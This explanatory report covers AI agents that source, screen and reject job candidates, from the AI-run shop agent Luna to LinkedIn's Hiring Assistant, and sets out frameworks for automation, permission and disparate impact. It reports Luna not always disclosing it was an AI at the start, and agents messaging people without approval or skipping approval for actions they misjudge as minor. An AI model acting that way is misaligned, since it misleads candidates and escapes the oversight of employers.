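# Agentic AI in recruitment: systems that source and screen candidates on their own, and who answers for them

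## How hiring works and what software does in it

A recruitment agent is software that keeps track of a hiring task, uses tools such as job boards and phone calls, and chooses its own next step. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) describes how one such agent, Luna, staffed a convenience store. Luna wrote a job advertisement, posted it on Indeed and other job sites, invited 20 people to a phone interview and made offers to a handful of them, sometimes about three minutes into the call. It also rejected people, including some with very good CVs and a background in computer science. Axel Backlund, one of the shop's two founders, paraphrased its reasoning as "No, this person does not have retail experience." He and his co-founder, Lukas Petersson, had thought that people with a strong understanding of AI would suit the job, but they watched the agent reject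 such candidates and did not intervene.

The shop is an experiment by its founders' company, Andon Labs, which studies how AI systems behave when they operate on their own. The founders do not present it as the best way to do business. Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that Andon Labs itself employs the two people the agent hired and guarantees their pay. That guarantee does not help the rejected applicants. Some of them may not have known they were dealing with software, because the agent disclosed that it was an AI when asked but did not always say so at the start.

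### The stages and the parties

Luna did alone the work that several people and companies normally share. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 American recruiting professionals in late 2025, divides this work into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering.

In job design, someone defines what the position involves, typically the hiring manager who needs the new colleague. The recruiter can then advertise and wait for people to apply (inbound candidates), or find and approach people who have not applied (outbound candidates). Strictly speaking, sourcing means only the outbound route. In screening, which comes before any interview or offer, applicants go forward, wait or are rejected. Interviews follow, often several with different teams or more senior staff, and the hiring manager may then choose someone to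 receive an offer.

Software can be used at any of these stages, including job design. The recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues used generative AI to define job qualifications, write rubrics for judging interviews, and summarise their conversations with candidates. A requirement that a language model adds to a job description can later cause an applicant to fail screening. At the interview stage, a program can conduct the interview while people make the hiring decision. Jabarian and Henkel tested this arrangement in a field experiment with about 67,000 eligible applications, mostly for entry-level service jobs. Applicants assigned to an AI interviewer received more offers than those assigned to a human one.

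Hiring with AI can involve five parties. The employer has the vacancy and makes the hire. The recruiter works in the employer's human resources department or for an outside agency. The vendor supplies the recruitment software. Many vendors' products run on a language model trained by another company, the developer. The candidate usually sees only the employer's name on an advertisement. A recruiter who pastes a CV into a general-purpose chatbot uses no specialist vendor. In the study by Surati and colleagues, 14 of the 22 professionals mentioned ChatGPT among their tools, and only one listed an "AI agent service".

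### From keyword search to agents

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) traces the development of recruitment software through five overlapping layers. The oldest is keyword search. A recruiter looking for payroll staff types a Boolean query (words joined by AND, OR and NOT), and the database returns every CV that satisfies it. Anyone can see why a given CV came up. But because the search matches words rather than meanings, a search for "payroll" misses a "wages clerk" with ten years' experience.

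Fixed knock-out rules are also simple. The software checks one field at a time (right to work, location, salary expectation, minimum qualification), and a wrong answer ends the application. These rules commonly run inside an applicant tracking system, the database an employer uses to store applications and track their progress. Many employers screen applicants with such a system, according to FindLaw's *Job Application Rejected Within Minutes?*, so a rejection within minutes can happen without any AI. The typical error is treating a blank field as a "no". Zhao and Wei propose that systems keep a third value, "unknown", until somebody has evidence either way.

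The large job platforms of the 2010s introduced learned ranking, with models trained on their records of clicks, applications, messages and hires. These models predict which candidates and employers will respond to each other, and rank the likeliest matches first. By 2017 LinkedIn had arranged its rankers in a cascade, in which methods that needed little computation narrowed a huge pool and more demanding ones sorted what remained. From about 2018 neural networks compared the whole text of a CV with the whole text of a job description, so exact wording mattered less. All these systems learn from ambiguous records. A person who did not apply for a job may have been unqualified or uninterested, or may never have seen the advertisement, and the record is the same in each case. The model therefore learns how people behaved on the platform, which is only loosely related to who could have done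 the work.

Hiring software has used large language models since 2023. They pull facts out of CVs, extract requirements from job descriptions, compare several candidates at once and write out reasons for their ranking. The reasons read well, which makes the output easy to trust. But when the campaign group Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026), the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI also outscored ones written by people, although the AI versions lacked obvious information. Two platforms are a small sample, but the first result is hard to explain away because identical CVs should get the same score, whatever one thinks of the candidates.

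The newest layer is the agent. It may ask the recruiter to clarify the role, search databases and the open web, piece together a person's career from several sources, compare the evidence with the requirements, draft a message and pass the case to a human. With these abilities, an agent can also make new kinds of errors, such as merging two people with the same name into one record, relying on an outdated web page or contacting somebody without approval.

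No layer has replaced the ones before it. One product may find people by keyword, drop some of them under fixed rules, rank the rest with a learned model, have a language model read the top few dozen CVs and let an agent write to the candidates who are selected. It makes sense for vendors to combine these methods, because keyword search is fast and some requirements have yes-or-no answers. A candidate who says "the AI rejected me" may therefore have been missed by the keyword search, dropped by a rule, ranked too low or passed over after a language model read their CV.

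Mistakes accumulate in automated hiring because each step can work only with what the previous step let through. Zhao and Wei describe a chain in which the employer's request becomes a structured list of requirements, the requirements are used to retrieve a limited pool from all available candidates, filters shrink the pool, a ranker orders it, and the system then weighs the evidence and acts. If the search, the filters and the ranking each keep 90% of the qualified people who reach them, about 73% remain after all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the final evaluation cannot recover the others.

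Research has concentrated on the earlier layers. Of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded, 24 dealt with recommendations from a fixed body of data and only two with systems that can contact people or change records elsewhere. They picked the works for contrast, so these counts do not measure the balance of research across the field, but there is clearly less evidence about agents that act than about software that ranks.

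### How many employers use AI in hiring

Employers usually automate hiring because of the volume of applications. Fortune (2026) reported that UK employers received more than 1.2 million applications in a year for fewer than 17,000 graduate roles, or about 70 for each place. Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, describes an "AI doom loop" in which employers use AI to cope with the volume, overlooked candidates respond by applying for even more jobs, and the volume grows. Chait has a commercial interest because Greenhouse sells software to employers, but the recruiters in the New York University interviews also complained of this cycle. Many of them felt pressure from management to use AI, and on the whole the recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency.

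About a quarter of US employers probably use AI in recruiting. SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the HR professionals who answered, 27% reported AI in recruiting and 39% reported it somewhere in HR. These percentages are approximate, because SHRM did not weight the answers and reports 1,908 respondents in the body of the report but 1,722 in the note on methods. AI was much more common in large organisations, with 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees using it somewhere in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. Since large employers attract more applicants, the share of applications handled with some form of AI is probably well above 27%.

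European use is likely lower. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share using it for hiring cannot be higher, unless some firms rent software without knowing that it contains AI.

Neither survey separates agents from other AI tools, and the common uses that SHRM lists are simple ones such as reading CVs into a database and scheduling interviews. LinkedIn reported a higher figure, finding that 93% of recruiters planned to increase their use of AI during 2026. Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026) repeats this figure. It measures recruiters' plans rather than their actual use, and LinkedIn promoted its own recruitment agents in the same announcement.

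### One vacancy and 600 applications

In a hypothetical example, an employer advertises one vacancy for a payroll administrator, sets the requirements and gives the early stages to an agent. The advertisement draws 600 applications. The agent rejects 420, holds 140 for a recruiter to review and invites 40 to interview. It also searches the profiles of 5,000 people who have not applied and messages 80 of them.

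The agent saves the employer time. At five minutes per application, a recruiter would need 50 hours to review all 600, but under 12 to review the 140 that the agent holds. Of the applicants, 70% receive a rejection that no person at the company needs to have looked at. Another 4,920 people never learn that the agent considered their profiles and passed them over.

The same numbers illustrate disparate impact, one of the main ideas in American discrimination law. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, whatever the intention behind it. The Supreme Court recognised the idea in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An employer can answer a disparate-impact claim by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. In April 2025 President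 Trump ordered federal agencies to give these cases low priority, but the order could not change the statute, so applicants can still sue on their own behalf.

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for spotting possible disparate impact. The rule divides each group's pass rate at a selection step by the highest pass rate of any group. A result below 0.8 is a warning sign, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination. A result above 0.8 does not rule it out either, particularly when the numbers are small.

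Suppose 300 men and 300 women apply for the payroll job, and the agent holds or invites 105 of the men and 75 of the women, rejecting the rest. The rates are 35% and 25%, so the women's rate is 0.71 of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold. If 22 men and 18 women are among the 40 invited, the invitation rates are 7.3% and 6%, the ratio is 0.82, and the same agent passes. The result depends on which step the employer measures, and an employer who checks only the interview list would miss the disparity in rejections.

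The 80 messages are harder to test for bias. None of the 5,000 people applied, so the employer has no applicant pool from which to calculate selection rates, and many online profiles do not state a person's sex or ethnicity.

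## The difference between scoring a candidate and acting on one

The agent in the payroll example judged its 600 applicants and also sent 420 of them a rejection. Zhao and Wei build their definitions around this additional action. A recruiting agent, as they define it, must keep track of a task, use tools, and choose its next step based on what it finds. They call the agent "action-capable" only if it can also change an external system or start a consequential communication under explicit authority.

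By this definition, some systems that people call agentic are not agents. A program that always classifies, summarises and scores a CV in the same order does not qualify, even if a language model performs every step. Two language models that play interviewer and candidate in a simulated conversation do not qualify either.

A consequential action is a step that changes a candidate's position. Zhao and Wei list the steps that should need explicit authority: contacting someone, sending out an interview or assessment, rejecting an applicant, generating an offer, saving a person's profile and updating the applicant tracking system. They do not include reading, comparing or ranking. A candidate may never find out about a saved profile or a changed status.

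Authority is the permission an employer has given the agent. Zhao and Wei include it in their definition of an action-capable agent, which is slightly awkward, because an agent that messages someone without permission has still acted. It is clearer to establish first what the agent did and then whether it had permission.

### From a hiring request to an action

Zhao and Wei write their chain from a vacancy to an action in symbols:

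q → q̂ → R → F → L → (evidence, judgement, action)

The system turns the employer's request into a structured list of criteria, searches for a pool of candidates, filters that pool and ranks a shortlist from those who remain. For each person on the shortlist, it gathers evidence on every criterion and judges whether the evidence supports the criterion, contradicts it or leaves it unknown. It then selects an action, which may be to shortlist the person, request more evidence, defer, propose a message or do something the employer has authorised.

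A fictional search for a senior retrieval engineer, a specialist in search systems, illustrates the chain of steps. The system turns the request into one requirement (experience of running such systems in production), one preference (multilingual work) and one open question (location). It could go wrong at this step by treating the preference as a requirement. It then searches for, filters and ranks candidates, cites a source for its judgement on each criterion, and drafts a message to a promising candidate. It cannot send the message until an authorised reviewer has seen the candidate pool, the filters, the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

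A scoring tool ranks or judges candidates but does not act on the result. Zhao and Wei separate judgement from action because language models write persuasive reasons, and a persuasive reason for rejecting a candidate does not authorise the rejection.

### Levels of automation and permission

Zhao and Wei use one scale for how much of the work a system automates, from A0 to A4.

| Level | What the software does | Example in recruitment |
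|---|---|---|
| A0 | Extracts or rewrites material | Copies job titles and dates from a CV into a form |
| A1 | Makes predictions or recommendations from a fixed body of data | Ranks the applicants in an employer's database |
| A2 | Supports a decision in several stages, with evidence for each criterion, and hands over to a person | Compares a CV and an interview transcript with a set of criteria for a recruiter |
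| A3 | Keeps track of a case and chooses its own searches and questions, but cannot take a consequential action outside | Searches the open web for engineers and returns a list with sources |
| A4 | Contacts people or changes external records under explicit authority | Calls applicants and interviews them |

A second scale, from P0 to P3, records the highest permission that a system has in the workflow.

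| Permission | Example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| P0: observe | Reads applications and extracts their contents |
| P1: recommend | Suggests which applicants to interview |
| P2: prepare | Drafts a rejection and waits for approval |
| P3: execute | Sends the rejection |

There are two scales because a system may be able to do things that its owner does not allow. In 2026, for example, the job site Indeed paused the mode of its Apply For Me service that submitted applications automatically, and kept the mode in which job seekers reviewed each draft first. This moved the service from P3 to P2, though the software did not need to become any less capable. The company attributed the change to feedback, and Zhao and Wei caution that its announcement is not evidence of a safety incident.

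Of the 40 works they coded, 27 describe systems that may only recommend, and eight describe systems that may prepare an action for approval. The two systems with permission to execute an action are the AI interviewer that Jabarian and Henkel tested and SimRPD, a dialogue system that talks to candidates to get their contact details.

Neither of these two systems decides whom to hire, so Zhao and Wei record authority over the employment decision separately. Their categories range from no role, through recommendations and automated intermediate decisions, to automated final decisions. Without this code, an AI interviewer that talks to thousands of applicants but leaves every hiring decision to recruiters would look the same as Luna, which interviewed people and then rejected them or made them offers. They found no work in their set showing that software can safely make the final decision.

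The word "intermediate" describes the employer's process. For an applicant whom software rejects at screening, the process is over.

### A scale based on what the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which covers agents in general, instead defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels are named after the user's role. In recruitment, an operator would run the search and call on the agent for help, while a collaborator would share the planning and the work with it. A consultant lets the agent lead but gives it advice and preferences. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action. An observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot redirect it.

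*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to rate the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. It traces the levels back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

Feng and colleagues agree with Zhao and Wei that a capable agent need not be autonomous. Its developer can require it to consult the user before every step. But a high level of autonomy is a poor guide to what an agent can affect. An agent that tags CVs overnight without supervision is highly autonomous by their definition, but it is far from A4 if it can only read and label. An agent that drafts rejections and waits for a recruiter to approve them is less autonomous, though its work affects applicants far more.

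The five levels also leave out the candidate. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in recruitment is normally the recruiter or the employer. Zhao and Wei's scales are more useful for judging what happens to applicants. The user's role still matters, because P2 covers both a recruiter who studies each draft and one who clicks "approve" 420 times in a row. Feng and colleagues identify such rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem for agents that rely on user approval. They add that an agent may find it hard to tell which of its actions are consequential. If it wrongly treats an action as minor, it will not ask for approval.

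### Rejection without an agent

Automatic rejection is older than recruitment agents. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces American employment discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup, which sold English lessons to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and that in early 2020 it failed to hire more than 200 qualified American applicants aged 55 or older because of their age. These allegations appear in the consent decree that ended the case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* (2023).

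According to the complaint, as reported by HR Dive, one applicant gave her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. About a day later she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The court approved the decree on 8 September 2023. It prohibits the company from screening tutors by age, and from asking for a date of birth before making an offer. No court ruled on whether the company had broken the law. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the parties had planned to examine first whether the tutors were employees at all, and to turn to the software's rejections only afterwards. They settled before the court had decided either point.

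The law firm Seyfarth, in *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), disputed the many news reports that called this the EEOC's first case about AI discrimination in hiring. Neither the complaint nor the proposed decree mentioned AI, and a program doesn't need machine learning to reject an applicant whose birth date it already has. Seyfarth added that an employer could never defend itself by arguing that the technology had forced it to discriminate.

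The software the EEOC described was a knock-out rule. It was not an agent, because it did not keep track of a case or choose between next steps. But it took a consequential action, and the company authorized that action by setting the rule. Any safeguard that applied only to agents, or only to AI, would not cover the software.

A score that triggers an email is harder to classify. Suppose a model scores each payroll applicant out of 100, and the employer's system automatically emails a rejection to everyone below 60. The vendor can accurately call the model a scoring tool, since it only produces a number. But the model, the threshold and the email program together reject people. The combined system is still not an agent, because it applies a fixed threshold and makes no choices.

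If a model scores applicants and the software around it rejects everyone below a threshold, the system as a whole is acting on candidates, even though the model only scores them. It is better to look at the whole system, because that is what the applicant deals with. This also makes the employer's part visible. If the employer raises the threshold from 60 to 65, the system rejects more people although the model has not changed.

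### People whom nobody rejected

A candidate can lose their chance of a job without being rejected. Suppose software ranks the 600 payroll applicants and shows 25 per page, and the recruiter reads only the first page. The other 575 have no real prospect of an interview, even though the software has sent no messages and changed no one's status, and the recruiter has not turned them down.

In this case the software scored the applicants, and the employer made the consequential choice by deciding how far down the ranking to read. That choice gives a lot of weight to small differences in rank. Zhao and Wei warn that a ranking tool may be unsuitable for high-stakes comparisons if a candidate's position changes materially when unrelated candidates join the pool. With such a tool, the applicant in 26th place might have been 24th if two other people had not applied. Unlike a rejection, leaving an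 applicant unread is easy to correct while the vacancy is open, because the recruiter can simply go to the next page.

An agent that passes over a profile has not taken a consequential action, because that person's situation has not changed. Some of the 4,920 people whom the agent never contacted in the payroll example did miss an opportunity. But every search passes over almost everyone, so a definition of action that included each omission would cover keyword searches as well as agents.

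The agent may still have acted on these people, because Zhao and Wei count saving a profile among the steps that should require explicit authority. They argue that an agent searching the open web can be intrusive when it combines facts from separate places into a single file, even if each fact was public. They also argue that information gathered for one search should not silently become a permanent record. So an agent that reads 4,920 profiles has acted on all of those people if it stores a summary of each, but not if it keeps nothing.

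### When an employer always follows the score

The threshold email shows how little may separate a score from an action. If recruiters would have rejected everyone below 60 anyway, the email program only saves them the typing. This suggests an argument that a score which an employer always follows is already a decision:

1. A decision about a candidate is whatever settles whether they go forward.
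2. If an employer follows the score in every case, a different score would produce a different outcome, and nothing else would.
3. The score therefore settles whether the candidate goes forward.
4. So the score is the decision, and the person who confirms it merely passes it on.

Courts have begun to treat some scores and recommendations as decisions or parts of them. In SCHUFA (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in some circumstances. In July 2024, an American federal court let *Mobley v. Workday* proceed, holding that software can take part in a hiring decision by recommending candidates as well as by rejecting them.

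The second premise is a factual claim and the easiest to dispute. Employers generally say that people remain involved. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. The university's researchers tested how AI recommendations affect human reviewers. They gave 528 participants a job description and five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified person included to disguise the study's purpose. Without AI recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. With recommendations from a biased AI, their choices followed the bias, whichever group it favoured. *BiasLab* (2026), a later paper on bias in language models, reports that participants selected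 the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

The experiment is evidence that people defer to software, because participants chose differently when they had no recommendation. High agreement alone would not prove this, since a good recruiter and a good tool should often agree. Participants agreed with the software in 90% of cases, so they did not always defer to it.

Recruiters in their own jobs may also be more independent. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared recruiters searching a CV database themselves, AI matching on its own and a combination of the two on the Danish recruitment platform Jobindex. The human recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation led to fairer results. Kaya works for Jobindex, so the company was studying its own platform. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that recruiters accept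 whatever the software proposes.

The argument is therefore about an extreme case, which some employers approach and others do not. Even then, there are reasons to treat scoring and acting differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare an AI adviser that can only recommend financial trades with one that can execute them. They call an environment "mediated" if a person must interpret the software's output or carry it out. On their 0-to-5 scale of efficacy, an agent with the same power to change its environment rates one level lower if that environment is mediated than if it is physical. A rejection email does not fit neatly into either category, since no person has to act on the agent's output and the agent does not touch a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could refine the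 scale, and all three matter in hiring.

The clearest difference is how easily a mistake can be undone. An employer who finds a fault in a score can correct it before any applicant hears the result. After a rejection, the employer can apologise and reopen the application, but by then the applicant may have taken another job or the vacancy may be gone.

An agent's speed lets a fault do more damage before somebody notices. At one minute each, a recruiter would take seven hours to make the 420 payroll rejections. If they spotted a mistake in the criteria after an hour, they would have turned down 60 people, while an agent could have turned down all 420. Scale is a weaker reason to distinguish scoring from acting, because a faulty score that every recruiter follows will eventually affect as many people as a faulty agent.

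The most important thing lost when an agent acts on its own scores is a person's chance to stop a bad decision. A recruiter who has agreed with the software 500 times can still reject its next result if it is absurd enough. Kyra Wilson, the Washington study's lead author, said that participants accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious. A reviewer may catch a crude error, such as the rejection of every applicant from one city, but miss a slight preference for one group. An agent also builds on its earlier steps, and Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound when no user intervenes. For example, an agent that wrongly rejects the best applicants may then start sourcing more because the pool looks weak.

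But Feng and colleagues also argue that if an agent needs only a simple approval to do something, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs none. A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it checks nothing, so the employer gains little protection from the approval step.

An employer who never departs from a score should not escape the rules on automated decisions by paying somebody to confirm it. But that does not make it safe to let software send the rejections instead. Applicants would get the same results while the score worked properly. If it began to fail in an obvious way, a recruiter who was still reading the applications might stop after a few dozen rejections, while the software would keep sending them.

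## What recruitment agents do today and how much they do unasked

LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant is an agent that looks for candidates, evaluates them and writes to them on a recruiter's behalf. A handful of employers began piloting it in October 2024. According to ERE Weekly, LinkedIn opened it to all customers in September 2025 as an add-on to LinkedIn Recruiter, its search product for recruiters. LinkedIn's engineers explained how it works in an October 2025 post, which ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale* (2025) summarises. LinkedIn launched a second version at the end of September 2026, so some of the 2025 design may have changed.

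### From a recruiter's request to a message

Each recruiter has a separate copy of the agent. A supervisor agent interprets what the recruiter wants, plans the work and passes parts of it to sub-agents for intake, sourcing, evaluation, outreach, screening and learning from feedback. Only the first four existed at the 2024 launch, according to ZenML's *Multi-Agent System Architecture for Autonomous Recruiting Agents* (2024).

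LinkedIn calls the design "plan-and-execute". A planner first breaks the task into steps, and an executor works through them, choosing tools as it goes. In the simpler alternative, ReAct, a language model chooses the next step after every result, without writing a plan. LinkedIn's engineers found ReAct too unreliable on its own because language models did not always follow instructions and sometimes made things up.

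*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) compared plan-and-execute with ReAct in 208 simulated business scenarios. Both did well when they had fewer than ten specialist agents to choose from. With 200, plan-and-execute generally called fewer irrelevant agents, while ReAct missed fewer relevant ones in several conditions. LinkedIn's supervisor has only a few sub-agents, so the design may matter less than its engineers suggest. If it does matter, plan-and-execute seems safer for recruitment, where an unnecessary call to the outreach agent could send somebody a message.

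A recruiter with a payroll vacancy would start by talking to the intake agent, which confirms the job title, location and seniority and infers whatever is missing. It then proposes qualifications, drawing on the recruiter's description, past successful projects, LinkedIn's labour-market data or the model's general knowledge. The recruiter reviews the qualifications before the agent evaluates anyone.

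After that, the agent can work in the background. The sourcing agent writes several search queries, runs them across LinkedIn's 1.2 billion profiles, stores possible candidates and rewrites the queries based on the results. It can look for people at companies that are growing fast or laying off staff. The evaluation agent compares each person's profile, CV and past engagement with the qualifications, and gives the recruiter a recommendation with evidence. LeadDev reports that LinkedIn has also connected the agent to employers' applicant tracking systems, so it can review CVs from people it did not find on LinkedIn. The agent keeps refreshing the pool and evaluating new applicants without being asked again, which LinkedIn calls "source while you sleep".

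The outreach agent writes and sends first messages and follow-ups. It answers candidates' questions using the requirements and standard answers from intake, and it can book a phone call with the recruiter. Recruiting News Network adds that the agent can handle some basic screening questions while the recruiter is away. This is execution (P3), the highest level on the permission scale.

The screening agent has a smaller role. It prepares questions for the call and can listen, transcribe and summarise. Candidates can ask for a human recruiter at any time, and the recruiter can take over. The second version appears to go further, because The Professions Cloud's *LinkedIn Hiring Assistant 2* (2026) lists voice pre-screening among its new features, along with memory and evaluation inside the applicant tracking system.

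### What the recruiter has to approve

According to ZenML, the recruiter reviews the qualifications before evaluation starts, chooses which candidates advance, and approves any changes to the qualifications that the learning agent suggests.

LinkedIn's description of its agent mentions no approval step before the agent sends a message. It says humans remain in the loop for every decision they are accountable for, but this is circular unless LinkedIn specifies which decisions those are. Fortune (2025) reported that LinkedIn's head of engineering expected people to oversee the assistant for the foreseeable future and said such systems were not accurate enough to handle most complex tasks for long. But people can oversee an agent without reading its messages. Those messages are consequential, and a recruiter who approved the qualifications one day may not have seen what the agent wrote to 80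 people the next.

LinkedIn was more cautious with another product, Hiring Pro, which drafts messages for a hiring manager to review, edit and send. Social Media Today reports a limit of five messages per job, which a manager can review with little effort.

The account of Hiring Assistant does not mention the agent rejecting anyone. Applicants with a poor evaluation presumably wait for the recruiter, who may not get to them.

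Recruiters also influence the agent without instructing it, because it learns from their clicks, shortlists and messages. For existing customers, it can also study activity from before they first used it. Changes to the written qualifications need approval, but the agent also adjusts its recommendations based on recruiters' behaviour. If a recruiter tends to contact people from large companies, the agent could begin to favour them even if no qualification mentions company size. LinkedIn says that this memory stays within the recruiter's environment, that customers control it and that it never trains language models. These measures help protect privacy, but they do not let the recruiter see what the agent has learned.

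LinkedIn also judges the agent's quality by recruiters' behaviour. Its engineers count a recruiter's engagement with a suggested candidate as a strong positive signal. Engagement shows that the agent has understood the recruiter's preferences, but not whether those preferences are good.

### How errors compound

Before Hiring Assistant, LinkedIn's engineers had divided the task of understanding a search into modules for locations, titles, companies and so on. One module determined whether "NY" meant the city, the metropolitan area or the state. Separate modules let several engineers work at once and improve one part without breaking another. But ZenML's *Building LinkedIn's First Production Agent* explains that errors compound, so two modules that are each right 90% of the time are both right only 81% of the time. The engineers accepted this because they expected to make each module very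 accurate.

If each of n stages has accuracy p, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ. A chain of five stages that are each 90% accurate is right 59% of the time. For the chain to reach 90%, each stage must be about 98% accurate.

The formula assumes that errors at different stages are independent and that nobody corrects them. Neither is quite true of Hiring Assistant. A recruiter who notices a wrong location while reviewing the qualifications can fix it. The evaluation agent's results also feed back into the sourcing agent's searches. If the evaluation agent wrongly marks down wages clerks for the payroll job, the sourcing agent may stop looking for them, and the recruiter will see fewer examples of the mistake.

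Errors at intake are also concentrated in particular vacancies, which an average error rate doesn't show. If the intake agent gets one vacancy in ten wrong, it measures every applicant for that vacancy against the wrong requirements, while the other nine vacancies are unaffected. With 600 applicants per vacancy, one misunderstanding affects 600 people. Reviewing the qualifications is therefore probably the most valuable of the recruiter's three approvals. It also takes the least work, because the recruiter does it once per vacancy.

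### Other agents on the market

Workday, which supplies HR software to large employers, sells a Recruiting Agent alongside HiredScore, its AI product for recruiting. Workday (2026) advertises that when an employer does not select a candidate, the agent automatically surfaces them for future roles. This could help a good applicant who came second, and it also means that people may be considered for jobs they did not apply for. Workday's screening tools are the subject of the *Mobley* lawsuit, which concerns who is liable for their results.

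Anna AI, an agent belonging to the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions, interviews applicants by voice. Recruiters then evaluate the interviews and decide whom to hire.

TalentScout, from the company DINQ, searches for people who match a written request. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. It asks the user up to four questions, one at a time, and asks for confirmation before searching DINQ's own index of people as well as professional, academic and open-source sites. It shows each person as soon as it finds them and fills in the evidence afterwards. After about 50 tool calls without a result it must change strategy, and at 100 it must stop and report honestly. Its only output is a list of candidates, so it cannot message them.

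For each candidate, TalentScout shows evidence only for the requirements that the person meets, and it indicates any uncertainty by lowering a confidence score. This should worry an employer, because a recruiter can see that the agent is uncertain about someone but not why.

| System | Does alone | Prepares for a person | Leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn Hiring Assistant (2025 design) | Searches, evaluates, sends messages and follow-ups, answers questions, books calls. Whether a recruiter can require approval of each message: undisclosed in ZenML's account | Qualifications, recommendations, suggested changes to qualifications | Approving the qualifications, choosing who advances |
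| LinkedIn Hiring Pro | Writes drafts from information about the job and candidate | Up to five messages per job | Editing and sending |
| PSG's Anna AI | Conducts the interview | A record of the interview | Evaluating the interview, making offers |
| DINQ TalentScout | Searches, checks sources, ranks | A list of candidates with evidence | Confirming the request, contacting candidates, all later decisions |

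The systems differ most in how they handle communication with candidates. Hiring Assistant and Anna AI deal with candidates directly, while the other two stop after producing a draft or a list.

### How much time agents save

The main argument for using an agent is that it saves time. LinkedIn reports that users of its assistant spend 48% less time reviewing applications and review 62% fewer profiles, according to ZenML's *Building an AI Hiring Assistant with Agentic LLMs* (2025). At those rates, the recruiter would read 228 of the 600 payroll applications and spend 26 hours reviewing instead of 50. If the two percentages describe the same work, recruiters spent about 37% longer on each application they read. That is good for those 228 applicants, but the other 372 would depend entirely on the agent's evaluation.

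LinkedIn also claims that candidates respond better. In April 2025, Fortune reported that candidates accepted 36% of messages when recruiters used the assistant and 28% when recruiters had found the candidates manually. The higher rate may be due to the assistant, but early customers may also have used it for jobs that were easier to fill. A randomised comparison would show whether the assistant caused the difference.

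Past the Bots' *LinkedIn Hiring Assistant 2 and the Rise of Recruiter-Side AI Agents* (2026), written for job seekers, repeats LinkedIn's claim that recruiters are four times more likely to contact the candidates the second version suggests. This is weak evidence that the candidates are better, because the new version remembers how particular recruiters and companies have hired before and so ought to suggest people they would want to contact.

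All these figures come from the vendor. Independent evidence of hours saved is scarce, and the recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues mostly described marginal gains. Still, an agent that reads applications overnight probably saves some time. It is harder to tell whether employers hire equally good people when recruiters read fewer applications, and measuring hours saved doesn't settle that.

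### A randomised experiment with AI interviewers

The evidence for AI interviews is much better. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, partnered with PSG to run a large field experiment with people applying for real jobs. The experiment covered 48 job postings, all for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

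PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned the eligible applications to a human interviewer, to Anna AI or to a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications in the first two groups. In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

Applicants assigned to an AI interviewer were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those assigned to a human, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it after 30 days, according to the 2025 abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 applicants assigned to a human had received an offer, 112 of every 1,000 assigned to the AI would have. Professional recruiters had not expected the AI to do so well.

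The AI interviews raised job starts by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%, but the retention figure counts everyone who applied. Among those who started work, roughly the same proportion stayed for 30 days in both groups.

The workers also did not perform measurably better or worse. Zhao and Wei point out that only some of the hires had performance records, and that the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers and months. It is reassuring that the extra hires did not seem worse, but this evidence is less complete than the evidence on offers.

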